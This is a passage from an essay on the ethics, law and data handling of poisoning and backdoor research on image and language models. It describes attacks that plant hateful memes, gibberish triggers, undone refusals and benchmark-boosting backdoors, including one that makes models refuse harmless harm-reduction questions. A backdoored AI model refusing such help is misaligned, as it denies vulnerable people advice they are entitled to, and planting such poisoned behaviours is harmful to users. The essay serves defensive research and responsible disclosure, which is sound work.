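Whether the extra information justifies that harm depends on what she measures. If she only has software compare the generated pictures with the original, she will learn little more from the meme than from a few well-chosen symbols, and should use the symbols. If she tests a filter that protects millions of users and finds it misses half the variants, the benefit could easily outweigh the harm.

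Unlike the cat and the invented symbol, the Happy Merchant meme demeans a group of people. A strict view of duty would forbid using a group's degradation as experimental material without its agreement, whatever the benefit. That view would rule out the meme, because the researcher can't obtain the agreement of everyone in the group.

Duties can also support using harmful images in a test. A company that runs an image service arguably owes its Jewish users some protection from antisemitic pictures, and it can't check that protection without using such pictures. If Jewish people helped design the test and its purpose was to protect them, it would be hard to say that the researcher was merely using them. Printing the same images to make a paper more striking would be much harder to defend. Under duty-based reasoning, the same meme can therefore be acceptable for one purpose and unacceptable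 for another.

Both kinds of reasoning favour using the symbol whenever it can support the claim, and they conflict only when it can't. For such conflicts, USENIX asks authors in its 2026 guidelines to explain how and why they chose one course when some principles would have led to another. It makes sense to establish whether the harmful content is necessary before deciding which kind of reasoning should prevail.

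### A test of necessity

A researcher can check this in three steps:

1. Name the claim that the experiment is supposed to support.
2. Name the feature of the content on which the claim depends.
3. Use the least harmful content that has that feature.

The claim needs careful wording, because a researcher can make any content necessary by naming it in the claim. For example, testing "This model can learn to draw the Happy Merchant" requires images of the Happy Merchant. A researcher who makes such a specific claim should say who needs to know it. The owner of an image service might need to know when deciding whether to replace a filter, but a reader who wants to understand how poisoning works probably doesn't.

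Here is how the test applies to some typical claims:

| Claim | Feature the claim depends on | Least harmful content |
|---|---|---|
| A model can learn a new figure from 20 pictures | The model doesn't already know the figure | Several invented figures |
| A filter misses new variants of a known hateful meme | Resemblance to that meme | Variants of the real meme, in the smallest useful number |
| A few examples can undo a model's refusals | The model has learned to refuse the request | Requests about a harmless topic that the researcher has trained it to refuse |
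| A few examples can undo a developer's own safety training | That training covers the request | The mildest requests that the model refuses |
| Some viewers recognise a hidden insult that others miss | Only some viewers know the meaning | An invented symbol whose meaning the researcher teaches to some volunteers |
| Members of a targeted group find the generated images hurtful | An existing hateful meaning | The real meme, shown to people who have agreed to see it |

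In the fifth case, the researcher could tell half the volunteers that the symbol mocks an imaginary nation and see whether they notice it more often than the others. That would test recognition without insulting a real group, but it couldn't measure how much a real insult hurts.

Under this test, Wu and colleagues didn't need a hateful meme for several of their claims, including those about how many pictures the attack takes and why it spreads to similar prompts. They explain the spread by the similarity between the prompts, which doesn't depend on what the planted picture means. Claims about viewers' reactions would have needed real memes, but the researchers used no human participants, partly to keep the work safe and ethical. That protected possible volunteers but also removed one of the best reasons for using the memes.

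The amount of harmful content matters as well as its type. When researchers experiment on working online services, USENIX expects them to look for other methods, even harder ones, and to scale the experiment down. The same principle suits harmful datasets. Wu and colleagues tried four sizes of poisoning set with four memes and two prompts, which makes 32 combinations for the basic attack. Generating 100 images per combination from the targeted prompts alone would produce 3,200 images, most of them resembling hateful memes to some degree. They could have used invented figures to find a suitable number of poisoned images and then confirmed it once for each real meme, which would have taken four models and 400 images.

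The test can also make part of a dataset safer. Souly and colleagues scored only compliance, so their poisoned examples could perhaps have used answers that sounded cooperative but were useless in practice. It's uncertain whether a model would learn to comply as readily from such answers, but researchers could check this in a small trial before collecting thousands of accurate ones. The model might still give real instructions at test time that it had learned elsewhere.

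A failed trial with a proxy is also the best evidence that the proxy is inadequate. Wu and colleagues reported no trial with a proxy. If researchers test several proxies and explain what each one failed to show, reviewers can check the evidence. Otherwise, reviewers have to rely on the judgement of someone who may already have done the work. Kohno and colleagues warn researchers against using ethical frameworks to justify a course they have already decided to take.

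An experiment that passes the test may still be unjustified because its claim is too unimportant to be worth the harm. Some content should also stay off limits even when a claim depends on it. If a question about poisoning could be answered only with sexual images of children, researchers should leave it unanswered.

### Experiments on the public web

An invented claim is usually a safe proxy when the poisoned data stays in a laboratory, as it has so far, but it may not be safe on the public web. Suppose a researcher makes up a mild skin condition and publishes 20 pages about it to see whether chatbots repeat the claim. Even if the pages contain no insults or dangerous instructions, someone with a suspicious mole might read one, decide that he has the invented condition and put off seeing a doctor.

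The researcher also loses control of the material. Automated programs may copy the pages into training datasets before she deletes them, and she cannot find everyone who later downloads those datasets. A chatbot may repeat the claim without the context that would have made a reader suspicious. A published correction might never reach the people who saw the original.

Her readers would be taking part in an experiment without knowing it. According to *The Menlo Report*, US rules let an ethics board waive informed consent if the research involves no more than minimal risk, the waiver doesn't harm participants' rights or welfare, the research wouldn't be practicable without it, and participants are given more information afterwards where appropriate. The skin-condition experiment would have trouble meeting these conditions, because a delayed diagnosis is more than a minimal risk and she can't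 tell her readers the truth afterwards without knowing who they are.

Such participants are easy to overlook. In an experiment outside poisoning research, researchers submitted flawed code to open-source software projects to find out whether the projects would accept it. Neither the researchers nor their ethics board recognised that this was an experiment on people. Kohno and colleagues report that the open-source community and other researchers judged it unethical, and that the researchers withdrew their paper. A poisoning experiment on live websites could involve several such groups, including comment moderators, site owners and people who assemble training data.

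Publishing a poisoned *model* raises similar problems. The company Mithril Security altered a language model to state a false fact while otherwise answering accurately, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Wu and colleagues cite this real example to argue that their own attack is plausible. But a stranger could have downloaded the model and believed the false fact. Mithril could have arranged a test with Hugging Face, with downloads disabled, to check whether the platform's review process noticed the change without exposing the public to the model.

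Researchers can often study the route from the web to a dataset without publishing anything false. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate from *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets Is Practical* (Carlini and colleagues, 2023) that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of the tokens in Wikipedia. Making such an estimate does not require vandalising millions of articles. Graf and colleagues ran their experiment on stored web pages, so it misled no visitors.

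The necessity test can narrow the remaining cases. To test whether new text on a public page will reach a training dataset, a researcher only needs text that is new and easy to recognise. She can post a true but unusual sentence on her own website and later search public datasets for it. She needs a false statement only to test whether a chatbot will repeat one as fact. Even then, the statement could be about something nobody would act on, such as the favourite soup of a character in an unpublished novel, and the page could end by explaining the experiment. The explanation might make a model less likely to repeat the statement, so the result could understate the danger from an attacker who leaves it out.

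For experiments on live services, USENIX expects researchers to reduce even small risks, and it doesn't accept similar past experiments as a justification for new ones. It explicitly rejects foreseeing a harm, going ahead anyway and then advising others on how to avoid it. So a researcher who expects people to believe that a disease she invented is real can't justify the experiment by adding a warning to the paper.

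## Who may hold harmful test data, and what should be published?

Researchers can usually collect copies of an antisemitic meme lawfully, but most countries make it a crime to create, possess or share sexual images of children, even for research. In the UK, the crime also covers AI-generated images (UK government factsheet on new legislation, 2026).

### Content that researchers cannot lawfully collect

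An experiment that planted this content in an image generator could break the law several times. The poisoning set and the reference pictures would be illegal to possess, and every successful test would create another illegal image.

Tools for creating child sexual abuse images are also due to become illegal in the UK. The *Crime and Policing Act 2026* makes it an offence to make, adapt, possess or supply a "thing" for creating such images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A thing can be a program, a service or information in electronic form, so the poisoned model would probably qualify even if the researcher deleted every picture. The poisoning set might qualify too.

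The Act lets ministers decide when the offence takes effect, and it was not yet in force in late August 2026. The government says the offence is aimed at offenders who optimise models to produce abuse images, and that it won't criminalise AI developers. But a researcher who poisoned a model in this way would also be optimising it to produce abuse images, though for a different reason. The Act provides a defence for people who act to prevent, detect or investigate crime, but the accused must prove it.

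Existing law also makes it hard for companies to test their own models. The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (November 2025) said companies are "legally blocked, or face significant legal risk" when they test whether a model can produce child abuse images, extreme pornography or intimate images of people who haven't consented. As a result, developers can't tell when their safeguards fail.

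The Act therefore lets ministers give authorised testers a legal defence. It became law on 29 April 2026, according to the law firm DWF (2026), and this power took effect two months later. Before testers can use the defence, ministers must make regulations, which both Houses of Parliament must approve, and then authorise particular testers. Ministers did not appear to have made any regulations by early October 2026.

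The UK government's press release *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* names AI developers and charities such as the Internet Watch Foundation as possible testers. The Act doesn't exclude universities. Ministers may charge fees, attach conditions to an authorisation and withdraw it, and the regulations may make breaking a condition a crime punishable by a fine.

Even an authorised tester might not be allowed to run a poisoning experiment. The Act defines testing as investigating whether someone made or adapted a technology to create illegal material, or whether it can do so. Examining a suspicious model clearly fits that definition, but training a new model on abuse images to see how many it needs fits less well. The defence also covers mainly sexual and obscene material, so it would give little protection to someone whose hateful memes broke a different law.

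Written instructions can be illegal too. The Act extends the existing offence of possessing guidance on abusing children to cover guidance on creating abuse images. This change was also not in force in late August. In the Scottish version, the accused has a defence if they prove a legitimate reason for having the guidance. A careful author would still leave out details that someone could use to plant this content.

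US federal law makes it a crime to knowingly possess child sexual abuse images, including computer-generated ones that look like photographs of a real child. As of 2025, the main statute (section 2252A of title 18) had no general exception for research or for testing AI models. It offered a narrow defence to someone who had fewer than three images and promptly destroyed them or reported them to the authorities. A tester who deliberately prompted a model hundreds of times could hardly rely on this defence.

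From 2 December 2026, the EU's AI Act will ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of an identifiable person without consent. The ban adds to the existing criminal law on images and covers putting such a system on the market, putting it into service and using it, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

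According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026), a company breaks the ban if it markets a system for this purpose, or markets one without reasonable measures to prevent it. Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) explains that if the content isn't the system's purpose, the ban applies only if the content is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome. A developer who had unknowingly trained on poisoned data could argue that the output wasn't foreseeable, but that argument gets weaker as more researchers publish warnings. Existing guidance doesn't settle the question. Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, points out that the European Commission's guidelines on prohibited systems date from February 2025 and don't cover the new bans.

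The AI Act exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service, according to Osborne Clarke's *AI Act EN Omnibus Redline* (2026), a January comparison of the Act with the amendments then proposed. But the same provision requires researchers to obey other EU law, and criminal law still applies to the images. Lewis Silkin mentions a defence for people who don't act "without right", but its scope depends on national law, so a project might be lawful in one member state and a crime in another. EU lawmakers have also provisionally agreed to extend the criminal law on child sexual abuse to AI-generated material, according to MLex's *EU lawmakers broaden definition of child sexual abuse crimes*.

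The AI Act's exemption matters more for intimate images of adults. A researcher who poisons a model so that it undresses people in photographs, and keeps it in her laboratory, may be exempt. She may lose the exemption if she uploads the model for public use.

Most researchers therefore have to test indirectly. For example, a researcher could train an image filter to block umbrellas, poison a generator to produce them, and count how many get past the filter. This would show how a filter copes with new variants from a poisoned model, but not how well a particular company's filter recognises abuse images. To measure that, the company could give its filter to an organisation that lawfully holds such images, which would test it and return only the error rates.

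### Illegal images in a "clean" dataset

Researchers can also acquire illegal images without meaning to. LAION-5B, released in 2022, is an index of links and captions for more than five billion web images. Developers used parts of it to train Stable Diffusion, including the version with filtered training data that Wu and colleagues mainly used.

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported 3,226 suspected entries of child sexual abuse material in LAION-5B. That is roughly one in every 1.8 million entries, far too few to find by browsing. Outside organisations had confirmed 1,008 of the suspected entries. Thiel considered 3,226 a significant undercount, partly because many of the links no longer worked.

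Thiel's method is a good example of indirect testing. He submitted links from the dataset to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft tool that computes a digital fingerprint for an image and compares it with those of known abuse images. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection, which can lawfully examine such material, helped verify the results. This let him establish what the dataset contained without building a collection of his own.

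LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed. Anyone who had already downloaded pictures from the original index might still have illegal ones, because removing the links did not delete those copies.

In a poisoning experiment, "clean" data means only data that the experimenter hasn't poisoned. A researcher who plants harmless pictures of purple creatures among 100,000 ordinary web pictures could still have illegal images in her clean data. She should use a version of the web dataset that someone has checked against lists of known abuse images, and find out beforehand how to report a match.

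LAION-5B is also evidence that filters might miss a harmful poisoning set. Illegal images remained in the dataset for more than a year, although its makers had tried to label unsafe pictures. Nobody is known to have planted them, and the few thousand images were unrelated, unlike those in an attack on one prompt. But the case shows that filters can miss even the content that developers have the strongest reasons to remove.

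### The people who handle the data

Researchers can usually hold hateful memes, insults and false medical claims lawfully, although hate speech laws vary between countries. Someone still has to collect and label this material and check what the poisoned model produces.

*Handling and Presenting Harmful Text in NLP Research*, published in 2022 by Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues, classifies harm by the type of content, by whether the researchers sought it out or came across it, and by whom it affects. Wu and colleagues, for example, sought out hateful memes, while most users of LAION-5B did not know that it contained abuse images. The people affected may be those the data depicts, those who handle it or those who publish work about it. The paper also proposes HarmCheck, a standard way for a team to document how it handled harmful text.

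Most of the evidence about distress comes from content moderators, who review posts for online platforms. In a 2024 survey by Ruth Spence and colleagues, moderators who saw distressing content more often reported more psychological distress and more *secondary trauma* (trauma symptoms in people who witness someone else's suffering). A survey at one point in time can't prove that the content caused the symptoms. Moderators also see far more of it than a researcher who collects 200 memes. But a researcher may have to study each picture closely, and even a small collection may be hard to bear for a researcher who belongs to the group the pictures attack.

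Simple changes to how images are displayed can help reviewers. In 2019, Sowmya Karunakaran and Rashmi Ramakrishnan tested two changes in a working content-review operation. They found that showing images in greyscale reduced the emotional impact on reviewers, but blurring the whole image made the work difficult. A year later, Anubrata Das, Brandon Dang and Matthew Lease reported that reviewers could work quickly and accurately with blurred images if they could reveal the parts they needed to see.

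How images should be displayed depends on what the reviewer is judging. Greyscale would make it hard to check whether a picture has Pepe's red lips, but it should hardly affect how the reviewer judges the Happy Merchant's hand gesture. A researcher could start with blurred greyscale images and let the reviewer restore colour or detail when needed.

The best way to protect the people who label images is to show them fewer. A full run of the meme study's basic attack would produce 3,200 pictures, which would take one person about four and a half hours to label at five seconds each. If software does most of the scoring, people need to label only enough pictures to estimate its errors. A few hundred might be enough, provided they include every meme.

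A team can also tell reviewers in advance exactly what they will see, keep sessions short and let anyone stop without losing pay or credit. A junior researcher may find it hard to refuse a supervisor, so the team needs to offer her that choice before the project depends on her. Reviewers of false medical claims may remember a claim but forget that it was false, so they should receive the correct information before the session ends.

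Researchers should also consider their readers. Kirk and colleagues recommend measures such as content warnings and disguising offensive words. Wu and colleagues put a warning on the first page of their paper and show the four memes on the second. Warnings let people decide whether to read on, but they may not make the images less upsetting. Victoria Bridgland and colleagues combined earlier experiments in a 2023 analysis and found that warnings made people more anxious beforehand and did not reliably reduce their distress afterwards. An author who can make the same point with a description or a cropped detail should probably do so, and put any complete images in a separate file.

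### What to release

Other researchers need enough material to check a result, but each extra copy of a harmful dataset could leak. Since its 2025 security conference, USENIX has expected authors to share their materials by default and to explain any exceptions. Researchers have made very different choices about poisoning data.

Lin and colleagues built BackdoorDM as an open benchmark, and its target content is so mild that there is little reason to restrict it. Because anyone can repeat the tests, a later team could check whether a surprising result, such as the near failure of BadDiffusion on celebrity faces, came from the attack or from the training settings.

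Wu and colleagues made their code public on GitHub, but researchers have to request the memes through Zenodo, a repository for research data. They must state their purpose, use an institutional email address and agree not to pass the data on.

Souly and colleagues released neither code nor data for their study of 250 poisoned documents. The gibberish data is easy to replace, since anyone can produce random tokens. The missing code is a bigger obstacle to repeating the gibberish experiments, because small choices about how to mix the poison into training can change the result. The harmful questions and answers are much harder to replace, because another team that bypassed an OpenAI model's safeguards, as Souly and colleagues did, might get different answers or lose access to the model. Withholding the harmful answers is easy to defend, but the team could have released the gibberish and the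 German translations, which aren't harmful.

One option between releasing a dataset and withholding it is to publish *checksums*, short strings that a program computes from files. Identical files have the same checksum, and changing even one character in a file almost always changes its checksum. With a list of checksums for the variants that Wu and colleagues used, a team that already had the 4chan collection could find the same pictures without anyone having to send a hateful image.

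Alternatively, the data can stay with a custodian, such as a university, that runs other people's code and returns the scores.

| Release | What another team can repeat | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Code and harmless data, open to all | The whole experiment | It can't test filters for harmful content |
| Open code, harmful data on request | The whole experiment, if approved | Copies may leak |
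| Open code and a list of checksums | The whole experiment, if the team has the source collection | It fails if the collection disappears |
| Open code, data held by a custodian | The scores | Outsiders can't inspect the examples |
| Neither code nor data | A new experiment based on the paper | Nobody can easily explain a different result |

### Do access checks work?

An institutional email address shows that an applicant is connected with a university or company, but not that she is honest, that her stated purpose is real or that her laptop is secure. Requiring one also excludes independent researchers, and perhaps members of a targeted group who want to know what a team has done with images that insult them.

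Vetting recipients doesn't always prevent leaks. In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its first LLaMA language models to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted a link to them on 4chan. One recipient was enough to defeat the restriction, although the speed isn't typical, because LLaMA attracted far more interest than a folder of memes would.

The risk grows with the number of recipients. If each has a 1% chance of leaking the data, and their behaviour is independent, the chance of at least one leak among 50 recipients is

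1 − (1 − 0.01)⁵⁰ ≈ 39%

With five recipients, it would be about 5%. The 1% is only an illustration, but the comparison suggests that the total number of copies may matter more than a strict check on each applicant.

A data owner can make leaks easier to trace by adding a few unique, harmless records to each recipient's copy. This may discourage careless sharing, although it can't undo a leak. The owner can also send less data. Someone testing a filter may need only 20 of the 50 variants of a meme, and probably doesn't need the captions that make them into a poisoning set.

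Access checks are more useful for material that is hard to find elsewhere, such as detailed answers to dangerous questions or a poisoned model, than for pictures of Pepe the Frog, which are easy to find.

### What reviewers can check without the data

Reviewers who see only a paper can check its calculations and whether its conclusions follow from the reported scores. They can't tell whether the same harmful question appeared in both the training and test data, which could inflate the attack success rate. They also can't tell whether a judge counted useless answers as successes, unless the paper includes examples or an error analysis.

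Private benchmarks have a similar weakness. FrontierMath, a set of mathematics problems for AI models, keeps most of its questions hidden so that developers can't train on them. Its creator, Epoch AI, didn't disclose OpenAI's funding of the benchmark until after OpenAI had announced a score on it. Epoch AI later corrected questions when an internal review found errors. Secrecy protected the questions, but outsiders had to rely on Epoch AI to reveal the funding and find the errors.

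A reviewer can learn a lot from a small sample. If at least 5% of the records in a large dataset had a particular fault, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of them more than 95% of the time:

1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95.4%

The conference could choose the 60 records, show them to a reviewer who has agreed to see such material, and keep no copy. The author must not choose the records, because a sample picked by the author would prove little. The review would reveal common faults, such as wrong labels, but not rare ones. Software could check for duplicates between the training and test data without anyone seeing the content.

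If an author publishes the checksum of the complete dataset when she submits her paper, an investigator can later confirm that she hasn't altered it. But a matching checksum doesn't show that the original data was good.

### When someone trains on released poison

A researcher may publish a poisoning set as a warning and later find it in someone else's training data. An automated crawler might copy it from a web page, or a developer might merge it with other datasets without reading the description. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor that made models output gibberish, and a public dataset could easily contain that many.

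Developers normally have little reason to choose a dataset of gibberish, but a poisoning set for fine-tuning often consists mostly of good examples, which might make it attractive. In *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks*, Wu, Hong and colleagues (October 2026) asked whether poisoned data could raise a model's benchmark score while also planting a backdoor. A higher score would give developers a reason to use the data.

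They counted an attack as successful only if it achieved both things. The gain on the benchmark is

Δ = score after training on the poisoned data − score of the starting model

and it had to be greater than zero, with a high attack success rate on separate test inputs. The team combined three tasks, two small language models (Qwen2.5-3B and Gemma 3 4B) and five situations that differed in which data the attacker controlled and how the developer used it. All 30 combinations improved the benchmark score. Attack success ranged from 82.33% to 100%, with 2% to 10% of the source examples poisoned.

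In one of the planted behaviours, the poisoned models refused harmless requests for help with preventing self-harm or reducing the danger of an overdose. A polite refusal contains nothing hateful or dangerous, so a filter for such content would probably miss it, but the refusal could hurt a person who needed the advice. This behaviour is a realistic target that requires almost no harmful material in the dataset.

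The results make it plausible that someone would adopt such data, but they don't show that anyone has. For two of the three tasks, Wu, Hong and colleagues compared the poisoned model with a model that had received no further training. A gain over that model makes the data look useful, but clean data might produce a larger one. The poison rates were also much higher than an outsider could expect to reach by posting on the web. The team designed its data to raise scores, which an ordinary research dataset might not do. Still, the experiment shows that a better score is no evidence that a dataset is safe.

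The first precaution is to state in the dataset's name, description and licence that it contains poisoned examples and that nobody should use it to train a model for release. Someone could easily mistake a dataset called "instructions-v2" for ordinary training data. These labels only help if people read them, and they don't stop crawlers from collecting the data.

Keeping crawlers from reading the text is therefore more useful. In a 2023 paper on benchmark data, Alon Jacovi and colleagues advised researchers to encrypt test data instead of uploading it as plain text. The same advice suits a poisoning set. The researcher can even publish the password beside the file, since the aim is to prevent automatic copying rather than to stop a determined person.

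Another option is to include a marker string, often called a *canary*, which is a long random code that appears nowhere else. Developers can search for it and remove any document that contains it. The files of BIG-bench, a large collection of tests for language models, include one for this purpose. The method works only if developers search for the code and it stays with the data. A code that appears only at the top of a file is lost when someone copies individual examples into a new dataset.

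Putting the code into every poisoned example could teach the model to treat the code as the trigger. The researcher could also add it to the clean examples, or keep it in a separate field that the training program ignores. The separate field is better for the experiment, but the code will be lost if someone copies only the text.

Canaries and checksums can fail to detect examples that have been rewritten. In BenchDoor, the attack still succeeded at least 90.33% of the time after a language model generated new training examples from the poisoned ones and software removed any new examples that were too similar to the benchmark. A rewritten example would have a different checksum and might well have lost its marker string. These precautions mainly protect against accidental reuse of the original files.

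Developers could also test finished models for backdoors that researchers have published, but they would need to know the triggers. If a backdoor produces gibberish or a purple creature, the researcher can print the trigger in the dataset's description. If it turns off refusals, anyone who read the trigger there could use it to misuse a model that had absorbed the data. The researcher could instead give the trigger privately to the main developers, and use a new random trigger for every dataset so that a leaked one would activate as few models as possible.
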